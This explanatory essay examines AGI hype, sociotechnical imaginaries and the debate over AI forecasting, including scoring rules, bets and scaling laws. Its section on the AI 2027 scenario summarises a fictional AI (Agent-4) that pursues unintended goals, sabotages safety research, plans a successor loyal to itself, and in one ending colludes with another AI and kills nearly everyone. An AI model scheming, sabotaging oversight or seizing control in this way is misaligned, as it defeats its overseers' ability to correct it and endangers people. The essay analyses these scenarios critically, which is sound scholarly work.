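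He lists nine uncertainties that keep deep hype going. Four concern the technology: what "general" intelligence means, what people would use it for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences: who would govern AGI, what it would do to work and inequality, whether it would shift the balance of power between states, whether it would threaten human survival, and what its developers owe everyone else. Promoters fill these gaps with what he calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined technologies that people treat as almost factual because they come from scientists and engineers. Such fictions can feed sociotechnical imaginaries, which are shared and institutionally backed visions of a social order reached through technology.

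Venture capital is central to the argument. Venture capitalists buy shares in young companies that may never make a profit, hoping that a few will grow enormously. Belsunces Gonçalves says that they speculate in four ways: they imagine future markets, put money into volatile companies, bet on technologies that do not yet exist, and present themselves as guardians of humanity's long-term survival. Vague promises help them, because investors with different hopes can support the same promise and a company can change direction without admitting failure. It is harder to do this with a narrow promise, such as that a new form of insulin will control blood sugar. He also says that investors explicitly encourage founders to overpromise.

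This explains a good deal about a start-up such as OpenAI, whose chief executive was a venture capitalist. It explains less about Microsoft, which had large profits to spend, or about DeepMind, which Google has owned since 2014. Belsunces Gonçalves also makes two different claims about feasibility, saying at first that researchers disagree about whether anyone can build AGI, and later that AGI works as a fiction "precisely because it is not technically feasible". The first claim is well supported, but much of the case for calling AGI hype depends on the second, which Belsunces Gonçalves asserts without resolving the disagreement.

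### Can anyone check the promises?

Nobody can verify a forecast before its date, so deep hype is a distinct category only if its promises can't be checked afterward either. Only some of Belsunces Gonçalves's examples meet that condition. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, which anyone can score because it has a date and a probability. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Legg's forecast will score 0.25 whether or not AGI arrives by 2028, so the score won't count for or against him. A 90% forecast would score 0.01 if AGI arrived and 0.81 if it did not.

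In September 2024 Altman said that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away. If that means two to four thousand days, he was predicting a date between early 2030 and late 2035, which is vague but could still prove wrong. A month later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later, so no arrival date from 2026 onwards would contradict him. Altman's claim about agents in the workforce is already partly testable. Gartner found in 2026 that only 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, while more than 60% expected to do so within two years. Agents have therefore joined some workforces, but whether that bears out his claim depends on what he meant by joining.

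Definitions cause more trouble than dates, because if nobody says what AGI is, its promoters can announce it or postpone it as they please. The forecasting groups have spent much of their effort on this problem, as the Forecasting Research Institute's detailed definition shows. According to press reports, OpenAI and Microsoft also agreed on a measurable definition, under which AGI means generating at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants could check whether a system had met that threshold, but the result would reveal little about what the system can do.

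Belsunces Gonçalves also describes AGI as an "ever-receding" horizon, but the forecast dates do not support this. The date in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers, for example, is now almost two decades earlier than it was in 2016. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, said in June 2025 that AGI would begin to happen in 2030, only two years later than the date Legg had given 14 years before. Belsunces Gonçalves suspects that shifts in the dates often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies, but he does not test this by comparing the dates with funding rounds.

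His argument is stronger for promises with no date or criterion, such as Altman's talk of abundance or Hassabis's hope that people will colonise the galaxy. It also holds in one respect for dated forecasts, because a company can raise money today on a forecast for 2035, and its executives may have sold their shares long before anyone can score it.

### Hype as a field of study

Belsunces Gonçalves co-founded Hype Studies, an international collective that investigates the politics and economics of technology hype. He treats hype as a tool powerful people use deliberately to gain money and influence, and asks who benefits and who loses. The first Hype Studies Conference took place at the Open University of Catalonia in Barcelona in September 2025.

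Sociologists who study the software industry have proposed a more neutral programme under the same name, in which researchers follow a promise for years without deciding in advance whether it is true. In their fieldwork they found that hype has become a professional activity. Software companies employ specialists in "analyst relations", who learn what firms such as Gartner look for and rewrite the company's promises to match. Hype also continues after a product goes on sale, because companies compete for places in the analysts' rankings.

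These sociologists also criticise early studies of expectations, which often assumed that promises would come true and rarely examined how people dealt with those that did not. This weakens the evidence for van Lente's cycle, because promises will seem more powerful than they are if researchers mostly choose technologies that succeeded. A fair test on AI would include failures, such as car makers' promises of driverless cars by about 2020, which attracted billions of dollars but were not met on time.

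### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel, an STS scholar at Virginia Tech, turned the charge of hype against critics in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. He used "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its technology but judges the technology bad instead of good. For example, companies that sell advertising claim that they can steer people's behaviour. A critic who warns that these companies control our minds repeats that claim without checking whether the advertising works. Vinsel added that academics have a stake in the hype too, because they win grants to study the dangers of each new technology. Van Lente's membrane interviewee had illustrated a similar point when he took a scholar's attention as proof of importance.

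The objection applies easily to warnings of catastrophe. Someone who says that AI may kill everyone implies that AI companies are close to building something immensely powerful, which is also what the companies tell investors. Belsunces Gonçalves calls such fears "wishful worries", a phrase from the historian David Brock for imagined threats that distract from present problems. He notes that Altman warned the US Senate about the dangers of AGI in May 2023, and that another of Altman's ventures, Worldcoin, is marketed as identity and financial infrastructure for the AI age. Altman was therefore warning about a problem while selling a remedy for it.

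However, some people who warn about AI call for measures that would hurt the companies. The Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023 called for a pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that a pause was not enough and that developers should shut everything down. Some investors also regard the warnings as bad for business. In 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen attacked them and called the deaths that would follow from slowing AI a form of murder. Belsunces Gonçalves counts both the warnings and the attacks on them as parts of deep hype. If both count as evidence for the theory, it is hard to think of a statement about AGI that would count against it.

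A warning can be both sincere and useful to the company whose head gives it. Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He can't have invented the fear to sell OpenAI's products, though it later helped the company recruit staff and present itself as the responsible developer. The company's interest is a good reason to get a second opinion, but it does not make the warning false.

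Vinsel's objection is therefore strongest against critics who accept a company's claims about what its systems can do, and much weaker against warnings based on independent tests, such as METR's measurements of the tasks that AI systems can complete.

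## The social order that AGI scenarios imagine

While critics of hype ask whether a technology will do what its promoters claim, other STS scholars study the society that promoters describe around it, including who owns the technology, who decides how to use it, and who has to adapt.

### Imaginaries and vanguards

Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim introduced the term "sociotechnical imaginary" in a 2009 comparison of nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. American officials mainly presented the state as a regulator that would contain a dangerous technology, while South Korean officials presented nuclear power as a way to develop the nation. Jasanoff and Kim first tied imaginaries to national projects, but in 2015 Jasanoff widened the definition to "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures" that people hope to reach through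 science and technology. A vision therefore counts as a sociotechnical imaginary only if it has wide support and the backing of institutions.

Stephen Hilgartner, who studied synthetic biology, used "vanguard" to mean a small group that promotes a vision of the future, and works to bring it about, before the wider society has accepted it. The vision may later become an imaginary or fade. Most writing about AGI comes from such groups, so an analyst who calls their vision an imaginary has to show that ministries, schools or voters have taken it up.

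In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev turned the concept into questions for reading a text. They asked what the future society looks like, who wins and loses, whether AI continues earlier progress or breaks with it, and how much room people have to change course. An analyst can also ask who is absent, what counts as success and which institutions still work at the end. For example, if a city's transport plan for 2040 shows driverless cars on every street and no buses, the planners have decided against buses without arguing for that choice.

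### A race with two endings

*AI 2027* suits these questions because it sets out who does what in each month. The story starts in mid-2025 with unreliable AI agents. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds AI mainly to speed up its own research, and by early 2026 its algorithms improve 50% faster than they would without AI. China concentrates its chips on one company, DeepCent, and steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027. In March OpenBrain fully automates coding. By September it has Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research. About 300,000 copies of it make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

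Agent-4 has not adopted the goals that OpenBrain tried to give it, and it plans to design a successor loyal to itself. The safety team finds suggestive evidence, such as Agent-4 doing better on some safety research when noise disrupts its thinking, as if it had been working to sabotage the research. A whistleblower leaks a memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. In October 2027, with DeepCent two months behind, the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

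In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, which designs Agent-5. Agent-5 wins over politicians with excellent advice, while China's AI secretly pursues its own goals. Both countries build robots and weapons, then agree in 2029 to replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor. The treaty is really a bargain between the two AIs, and in mid-2030 the successor kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

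In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate, brings in outside researchers, catches the model lying and shuts it down. It then builds models that reason in plain English so that people can check their plans. The president uses emergency powers to shut the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's AI computing from 20% to 50%. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028. In AI 2027's summary, it obeys the committee, which uses its power largely for good. China's AI is still hostile but weaker, and it cooperates in return for resources in deep space.

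### Who decides in the story

In AI 2027, almost every important decision belongs to OpenBrain's executives, the president and his advisers, China's leadership, or the AIs. In the slowdown ending, the oversight committee grows to between ten and twenty people, half of them technology executives. Congress issues subpoenas and votes payments to displaced workers. European governments, India and others demand a pause, without effect. The Middle East, Africa and South America "watch uneasily, recognizing their growing irrelevance".

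The public has a little more influence. Its anger helps to swing the vote in the slowdown ending. In the race ending, most Americans want negotiations with China, but the president keeps racing. Elections continue, and in 2028 every candidate promises some combination of safety and victory over China. Courts appear mainly because the committee wants to avoid provoking them.

Success means that humans stay in control, grow rich and launch rockets into space, but only a few of them hold that control. The committee's members mostly avoid the question of whether its AI should serve all of humanity or only Americans.

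Huang's complaint that one or two people decide everything fairly describes the vote in *AI 2027*. But the authors list concentrated power among the scenario's main dangers, and they state in a note that they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending. In the scenario, the claim that AGI is inevitable comes from the technology industry and the intelligence agencies, which have an interest in it, and Congress does not believe them. In the race ending, the AI uses the fear of China to win more freedom.

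The close reading supports a narrower criticism, that the authors could not find a believable way for a wider group to take control. Eli Lifland told AXRP that they tried for a while to write a good ending that did not rely on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but the geopolitical assumptions it needed never seemed realistic. That may reflect the limits of their imagination or how governments would really behave, and we can't tell which by reading the text more closely.

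### What the story form adds

The authors were more confident in some parts of the scenario than in others. They based events up to the end of 2026 largely on trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI speeds up its own development in the scenario, and they thought the step from automated coding to superintelligence could plausibly take anywhere from a fifth to five times as long as in the story. Lifland told AXRP that they tried to choose the most likely course for the main points, including whether AI would develop the wrong goals and how involved the government would get.

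The authors then added details they considered unlikely. They gave the particular goals that Agent-4 develops a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, but the story needed a villain with definite goals. Lifland thought that hostile superintelligences in charge of everything would very probably be fatal, and that biological weapons were just one way it could happen. The 6–4 votes create a fork in the plot, and the authors did not claim to have estimated the margin. Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging, and the authors credit him with the fun parts.

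The effort of rewriting helped to keep the story in 2027 and also limited how much the authors' own timing research influenced it. The team finished some of its timing forecasts late, and Lifland said they mainly explained the authors' reasoning and changed little in the plot.

Choosing the most likely event at each step also makes a story too calm. Lifland imagined a 3% chance each month of something extremely strange. Over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event would be about 63% (1 − 0.97^33), but a writer who picked the most likely outcome every month would include no such events. Lifland thought the team had probably included too few strange events, although each addition would have given critics something easy to attack.

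The second ending has a similar effect on readers, who may assume that two endings of similar length are equally likely. The authors wrote the race ending first, following what seemed most plausible, and then looked for the most likely way for humans to stay in control. They meant the second ending partly as an answer to "what would success look like?"

### Two chief executives, one vision

The heads of AI companies have more power than scenario writers to put a vision into practice. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, Barkett (2026) compared two essays that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei wrote for the general public and published on their personal websites in the autumn of 2024. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* is about 1,000 words long and prophetic in tone. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, which is about 10,000 words long, Amodei hedges and works through biology, poverty and government in detail.

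Barkett found four rhetorical moves in both essays. In the first, "self-exemption", the writer distances himself from grand prophecy and then makes one. Amodei criticises AI leaders who talk like prophets leading their people to salvation, then forecasts the defeat of most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan. The second, "teleological naturalization", presents AGI as the next stage of history. Altman traces history from the Stone Age through farming and industry to the Intelligence Age, and reduces decades of disputed research and investment to the words "deep learning worked".

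The third move, "qualified acknowledgment", is to admit a danger without letting it change the conclusion. Altman concedes that jobs will change, then says that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter. The fourth, "implicit indispensability", is to make the company seem necessary without mentioning that it is a business. Neither essay discusses investors, revenue or competitors, and "we" shifts between humanity and the company. James O'Sullivan, a lecturer at University College Cork, similarly criticizes technology "prophets" who present themselves as the only people able to keep superintelligence safe in his Noema essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*.

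Barkett argues that two rivals with different cultures would normally try to sound different, so the resemblance probably comes partly from their companies' shared position. But the two men may also think alike because they worked together at OpenAI, where Amodei was a senior researcher before he co-founded Anthropic. Barkett accepts that imitation and market pressure may also contribute. He limits the claim to companies in the same position as these two and knows of no third, so nobody can yet test it on a new case. Essays by the heads of Meta or Google DeepMind would show whether the pattern extends further, as would essays by executives in medicine or energy, who may use the same moves whenever they write about their industry's future.

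The study examines two men's essays and has no evidence of how readers responded, so Barkett calls the essays attempts to establish an imaginary. In Hilgartner's terms, they are vanguard visions.

### Governments and movements

National strategies come closer to Jasanoff's definition because governments attach budgets to them. Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach studied those of China, the United States, France and Germany in *Talking AI into Being* (2022). According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, the study found that all four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, linked it to earlier technological progress, and concluded that the nation needed leadership. The futures they promised differed with each country's politics and economy. China's 2017 plan, for example, aimed for world leadership in AI by 2030, while Germany promoted the brand "AI made in Germany". Bareis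 and Katzenbach argued that such visions become hard to abandon, because governments that have spent heavily want a return.

These strategies predate ChatGPT and concern AI in general, so they show little about whether governments accepted AGI. Governments also have to justify spending in strategy documents, and a plan for hydrogen would probably present hydrogen as vital too. Comparing the AI strategies with plans for other technologies would make the study stronger.

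In a 2024 paper in *First Monday*, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the vision of AGI to a group of movements they call TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, these movements hope to enhance or surpass human beings through technology, to do good by calculation, or to give great weight to the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members and funders and descend from eugenics, the programme of improving humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was also a president of the British Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres want engineers to build testable systems with a defined purpose instead of AGI.

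People grouped under the label do have personal links. DeepMind's founders, for instance, met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference on the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence will run beyond human control or understanding. But James Hughes, a left-wing transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh objected in 2023 to Torres's earlier essays, arguing that the label ignored the futurist left and treated loosely connected people as a conspiracy. Ozy Brennan argued in Asterisk magazine in 2024 that the label lumps together people who disagree about a great deal, including whether anyone should build AGI.

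The slowdown ending of AI 2027, with its rockets and its new age, fits the TESCREAL description well. The race ending, in which the pursuit of AGI kills nearly everyone, fits less easily. Torres answers that people who fear AGI and people who want to hurry it often share the same utopia and differ over the risk. This is true of many of them, but it does not explain why one group lobbies for a halt and the other against regulation. That difference matters more to a government than their shared intellectual origins. Huxley's membership of a eugenics society is also not evidence about when AGI will arrive.

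### Would another reader find the same thing?

Two careful readers should agree on who sits on the Oversight Committee but may well disagree on whether the authors approve of it. Readers could also disagree about how Barkett applies his categories. He cites Altman's admission that the story "will not be an entirely positive" one as an example of Altman exempting himself from hype, but it fits equally well under qualified acknowledgment. His evidence that Amodei treats progress as inevitable includes the words "If not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", which come from a passage about democracy, not the arrival of AGI. Altman's path to the Intelligence Age also depends on "human will", which another reader could take as a reference to choice.

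Barkett's test for a real hedge is whether it narrows the later claims or introduces genuine alternatives. Other readers could apply that test to the same passages without seeing his answers, but he reports no second reader. Social scientists often measure such agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. If two readers sort 100 passages into "inevitable" and "open", each using both labels equally often, and agree on 80, chance alone would give about 50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.6. Many discourse analysts would reply that they offer an argued interpretation, which others can challenge by quoting the text, as with the passages above. That is reasonable for a single essay, but it is weaker support for the claim that a rhetorical structure recurs across an industry.

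Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison would also benefit from a larger sample. They use one text for each of three camps: MIRI, which warns of extinction; the investor Marc Andreessen, who wants faster AI development; and DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, which concentrates on present harms. A study they cite by Onur Bakiner examined 302 responses to the draft of the European Union's AI Act and found competing imaginaries among the groups that replied. Early in the paper, Oldenburg and Papyshev state that all three camps treat the path of technology as predetermined, but they later interpret DAIR as believing that AI is not inevitable and that communities can reject it. MIRI's call for an international halt is also hard to reconcile with a fixed path.

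The method finds visions of social order on every side of the debate. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly. The main actors in their future are the firms that adopt AI, the workers who supervise it, and regulators. Courts, companies and labour markets survive, and success means that society can absorb mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor say that their view is a prescription as well as a prediction. Like Altman's, their picture is an imaginary, since they had to assume that existing institutions would keep control. It may seem less like one because it resembles the present.

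### Whether the vision affects the forecast

A forecast can contain a vision without being wrong. A forecaster who hopes for AGI and one who fears it can fit the same curve to the same data on computing power. *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies one way a vision can do damage: biased assumptions about which systems are feasible lead to unrealistic scenarios, which distort decisions about what to encourage or prevent.

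A vision can also lead a forecaster to leave out people who could change the result. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a single company dominates, so one committee can decide for the whole country. By early 2026 several American companies were competing closely for the lead, and the group published a new scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which two rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. A vote to slow down inside one company would achieve much less in that scenario. The assumption of a single dominant company affected the politics of *AI 2027* far more than it affected the estimates of computing power.

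An analyst could test this kind of criticism by listing in advance the actors that a scenario omits or treats as powerless, such as courts, unions or the European Union, and later checking whether they changed anything. The same test of *AI as Normal Technology* would need its own list, perhaps beginning with an AI company that automates its own research before the rest of the economy has adapted.

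In a joint statement published in November 2025, the two groups of authors agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. Much of their dispute is therefore about what the systems will be able to do, and when.

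## The forecasters' case for putting numbers on the future

Forecasters see a large advantage in numbers over words because two people who disagree about what AI will be able to do by a certain date can each write down a probability and later compare it with what happened. Their other arguments concern people who have to make decisions long before anyone can check a forecast.

### Words and scores

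In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, learned that a reader at the State Department had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds than the 65 to 35 Kent had in mind. He asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant. Their answers ranged from about a 20% to an 80% chance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who retells the story in *Superforecasting* (2015), argues that vague language can hide a disagreement even from the people who wrote it.

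Vague language also protects forecasters from being proved wrong, since a claim that AI "could" replace most office workers within ten years is compatible with any outcome. Tetlock asked 284 political experts for numerical forecasts instead, and reported in 2005 that on average they did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Tetlock, Jeffrey Friedman and others later rounded nearly 900,000 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to the kind of broad categories that analysts express in words. The rounding made the forecasts less accurate, especially those of the best forecasters.

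Those questions mostly concerned events a few months away. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* discusses a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters and subject specialists estimated long-term risks. It finds limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects such as AI, to distant dates or to events unlike those they have practised on. The two groups disagreed more about AI than about anything else. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 predictions about AI timelines in which experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts, or from earlier predictions that had failed.

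In her conversation with Saffron Huang, Jessica Dai pointed out that forecasters can also fake a good record. Suppose a forecaster gave ten events a 70% chance and nine of them happened, so she seems too cautious. If she now gives 70% to three events that she is sure will not happen, nine of the thirteen events, or 69%, will have happened, and her record will look almost perfect. The Brier score removes the incentive to do this, because each dishonest forecast adds a penalty of 0.49 (0.70²), while an honest forecast of zero would add nothing.

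However, a scoring rule can't fix a badly chosen question. Huang's example was a popular Metaculus question on whether machines would match humans by 2040. The test is whether an AI can answer exam questions in physics, mathematics and computer science as well as three graduate students. Huang would rather have a good explanation of how AI develops than an accurate date for such a milestone.

Dai also suspected that if an event in the scenario failed to happen on time, the *AI 2027* team would say the general trend still held. Bets make that excuse harder to use. The team invited sceptics to bet against them and announced two wagers soon after publication. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that AI would not reach the team's "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit will pay $800 if a panel decides in April 2028 that *AI 2027* was as accurate as an older scenario by Daniel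 Kokotajlo, and will collect $100 if it was not. Kulveit's bet makes sense only if he puts his chance of losing below one in nine. The colleague who announced it thought it was a bad bet for Kokotajlo.

The team also made a checkable forecast about politics, which Huang found the weakest part of the scenario. They predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. A critic who thinks the team underestimates the public can offer a different figure.

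### What happens otherwise

Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on a programme that would halve the chance of an AI accident costing $100 billion. If the chance without the programme is 10%, halving it saves $5 billion on average. If the chance is 1%, the saving is only $500 million, less than the programme costs. An official who refuses to estimate the chance cannot tell whether the programme is worth its cost.

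She also needs to know how much the programme would help. Sarma and colleagues concede that officials have often ignored forecasts, partly because they cannot tell from a bare figure, such as a 20% chance of some event, whether anything they do would change it. They recommend asking how the forecast would change under different policies. Even then, a government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast but act differently because they give different weight to security risks and the benefits of innovation.

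The critics' objection to default paths applies here too, because the case without the programme already includes decisions to fund and permit AI. Dai contrasted AI 2027 with climate science, where researchers often pair a projection with recommended action. She compared publishing the scenario to a climate scientist writing a novel about a warmer world without proposing any response.

The objection shows that forecasters should state which decisions they assume in their baseline. But a baseline is still necessary, since a critic who wants a law to slow AI also has to believe that events would go worse without it.

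### Forecasts that hope to fail

Forecasters of catastrophe want their forecasts to be self-defeating, as a footnote in AI 2027 makes clear, but wanting this doesn't show that their warnings work.

Dai suggested that a forecast helps when people's natural reaction to it is also useful, as when a frightened reader writes to a member of Congress. Her example of the opposite was the 2016 American presidential election, when forecasts strongly favoured Hillary Clinton and may have persuaded some of her supporters that they did not need to vote. She admitted that this effect is hard to prove, since few people would say they stayed at home for that reason.

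Different audiences can also take different messages from the same predicted date. A forecaster may mean it as a warning that AI companies could soon be powerful enough to impose a dictatorship, which is a reason to slow AI down. An investor may conclude that the companies' revenue will grow a hundredfold and see a reason to buy their shares.

Some people who share the forecasters' fears think dates are the wrong way to express them. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argued in *Enough about AI timelines* (2025) that talk of timelines causes panic and quibbling, and that the public already has enough evidence to act. In the discussion that followed, a defender of forecasting replied that empirically grounded forecasts had drawn the attention of people in government who would otherwise have worked on other problems. Both may be right, because an argument detailed enough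 to persuade an official may bore or frighten a voter.

### If independent forecasters stopped

Company executives would still make predictions if everyone else stopped. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027. Such statements can attract investors and influence policy, and independent forecasters argue that nobody else would check them.

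Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* shows what such a check involves. Redwood, a non-profit that studies AI safety, proposed calling the prediction clearly false if AI systems obviously lacked the expected abilities by the start of July 2027. At a minimum, the systems would have to fully, or almost fully, automate AI research and development. The writer expected the prediction to fail, although he thought AI might by then roughly double the speed of research engineering inside the leading companies. Employees of those companies could judge the result fairly easily, but outsiders might have to wait because a company can keep its most capable system private.

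Critics doubt that the outsiders are independent enough. In a discussion posted as *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a reader defended Kokotajlo by noting that he had left OpenAI over safety. Gyges, a critic of the scenario, replied that leaving shows at least one serious disagreement with the company, but doesn't show that he rejects its other assumptions about AI.

Outsiders may also use evidence that comes from companies. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its new model's score.

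An independent forecast can make a company's promise more persuasive. Investors may discount a chief executive's predicted date because he has shares to sell, but they have less reason to discount the same date when it comes from someone who was ready to give up his own shares. Independent forecasters therefore restrain companies mainly when they disagree with them, as Redwood did.

### Acting on a flawed model

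In June 2025 a physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model behind AI 2027's dates. Titotal objected to readers treating a "shoddy toy model" as rigorous research and basing life decisions on it, though not to people building rough models or writing stories about the future. Titotal declined to offer a replacement, saying that a precise forecast would only make people overconfident, and advised them to choose plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would backfire if they were badly wrong.

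Zvi replied in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* (2025). He accepted many of the corrections and agreed that AI 2027 had understated its uncertainty, as he thinks most timeline forecasts do. His own median was substantially later. But he argued that people can't put off decisions until the models are as good as those in physics, and that a rough model is better than a guess or no probability at all. He agreed that a model must meet some minimum standard as well as being the least bad one available, but he thought this one did.

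Other defenders of the forecast argued that inaction is also a bet, since a student who stays on her present course because she distrusts every forecast acts much as she would if she expected AI to change little during her career. They also doubted that AI policy offers plans that are robust across different timelines. Someone who expects AGI within a few years might join a state government now or work with the administration in power, while someone who expects it in thirty years might spend a decade building expertise.

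An example with invented payoffs shows what the disagreement depends on. Higher numbers are better.

| Plan | Advanced AI arrives soon | It arrives decades from now |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 10 | 1 |
| Patient | 2 | 6 |
| Robust | 5 | 5 |

If the chance that advanced AI arrives soon is *p*, the urgent plan is worth 10*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 9*p*, on average. The patient plan is worth 6 − 4*p*, and the robust plan is always worth 5. The patient plan is best when *p* is below 25%, the robust plan when *p* is between 25% and about 44%, and the urgent plan when *p* is higher. Anyone who picks the patient plan to get the best average result is acting as if *p* were below 25%, even if she has never named a number.

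Now suppose the robust plan is worth only 3 in either case. It is never the best choice, because the better of the other two plans is always worth at least 4.4. Titotal's advice is sound if a good compromise exists, and the defenders are right if every compromise is poor. Whether or not a good compromise exists, a rough probability is enough to choose a plan, which weakens both the demand for a rigorous model and the case for a precise date.

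The payoffs of preparing early are disputed. A reader commenting on *Broad Timelines* argues that most people should prepare for early arrival even if they are unsure of the date, because fewer people are working on that case, it is more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for a world that has changed less. Sarma and colleagues give the opposing argument that premature rules can burden start-ups more than established companies and discourage useful research. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions never pursued. If officials consider only the risk of doing too little, they can justify almost any spending on precaution.

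Defenders also thought that the personal decisions people had made in response to AI 2027, such as saving less or postponing children for a few years, were reasonable hedges. That is easier to accept for saving less than for postponing children, since some people who wait will no longer be able to have them.

A bad model can also do more harm than no model. In 2010 the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that economies shrank by 0.1% a year on average when public debt exceeded 90% of national income. Politicians cited the work to support austerity. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, and two colleagues found a spreadsheet error and other problems, and calculated average growth of 2.2% instead. Critics of forecasting can argue that the wrong figure had the authority of a calculation for three years, and forecasters can reply that Herndon found the mistake because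 he had a spreadsheet to check.

The AI 2027 team responded similarly to titotal. They fixed several mistakes, paid a $500 bounty for them and published a revised model with dates generally a year or two later. But one of Zvi's readers observed that peer review comes before publication, and that most people who will ever read AI 2027 saw the uncorrected version.

### What forecasters already accept

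The RAND Corporation report by Sarma and colleagues, published in April 2026, comes closer to the critics' view than AI 2027's footnote did. Sarma and colleagues discuss reflexivity, the way forecasts and events affect each other. They write that AGI forecasts "are not neutral observations of an external reality" and describe them as inputs to a system that responds to expectations. Optimistic forecasts can attract money and skilled people and make regulation seem urgent, while pessimistic ones can reduce investment or encourage complacency. Sarma and colleagues also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so they may make the same mistakes.

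Language models drafted most of the report, so the passage is weak evidence of how forecasters would describe the problem in their own words, but the researchers who directed and reviewed the work put their names to it. They thanked Kokotajlo and Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, for comments, though neither necessarily endorsed it.

Sarma and colleagues do not account for reflexivity in their own ratings of the evidence. They trust capital investment as evidence because it shows what the industry believes about near-term progress. If optimistic forecasts attract investment, some of that money reflects the forecasts and cannot independently confirm them. The same problem affects their argument that forecasts are more credible because surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates, because people who answer surveys and trade on markets can read the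 models. Sarma and colleagues advise officials to allow for reflexivity when they use a forecast, but give no method for adjusting the forecast itself.

### What the two sides still dispute

Forecasters and their critics still disagree about:

- whether skill at forecasting events a few months away is any guide to forecasting AGI;
- whether a forecaster can describe a default path without treating the decisions of companies and governments as settled;
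- whether public warnings of early AGI do more to slow AI development or to speed it up;
- whether independent forecasters mostly check companies' promises or make them more believable;
- whether there are good plans for AI that work for both early and late arrival, and so do not depend on a probability;
- whether a rough numerical model improves decisions even when most readers will overlook its flaws;
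- whether the influence of a forecast on events should change the forecast itself, or only how people use it.

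## Are AI scaling laws laws of nature?

Forecasts of AI rely on two kinds of regularity that people often confuse. A scaling law relates a model's expected error to the amount of compute used to train it, regardless of the date. A trend such as the growth in task length measured by METR describes how capability changes over time, so it also depends on how fast companies spend and improve their methods. Moore's law is also a trend over time, although people usually compare it with scaling laws.

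### The formula and its revision

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes, up to 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and measured their loss. Loss is a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It falls as the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. When a developer divides the compute in the best way between a larger model and more text, the formula is:

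L(C) = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant that the researchers fitted to their results. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of about 11%. A model with a loss of 2.0 typically gives the correct token a probability of about 13.5%. With ten times the compute, the loss would be 1.78 and the probability about 17%. To halve the loss, a developer would need 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

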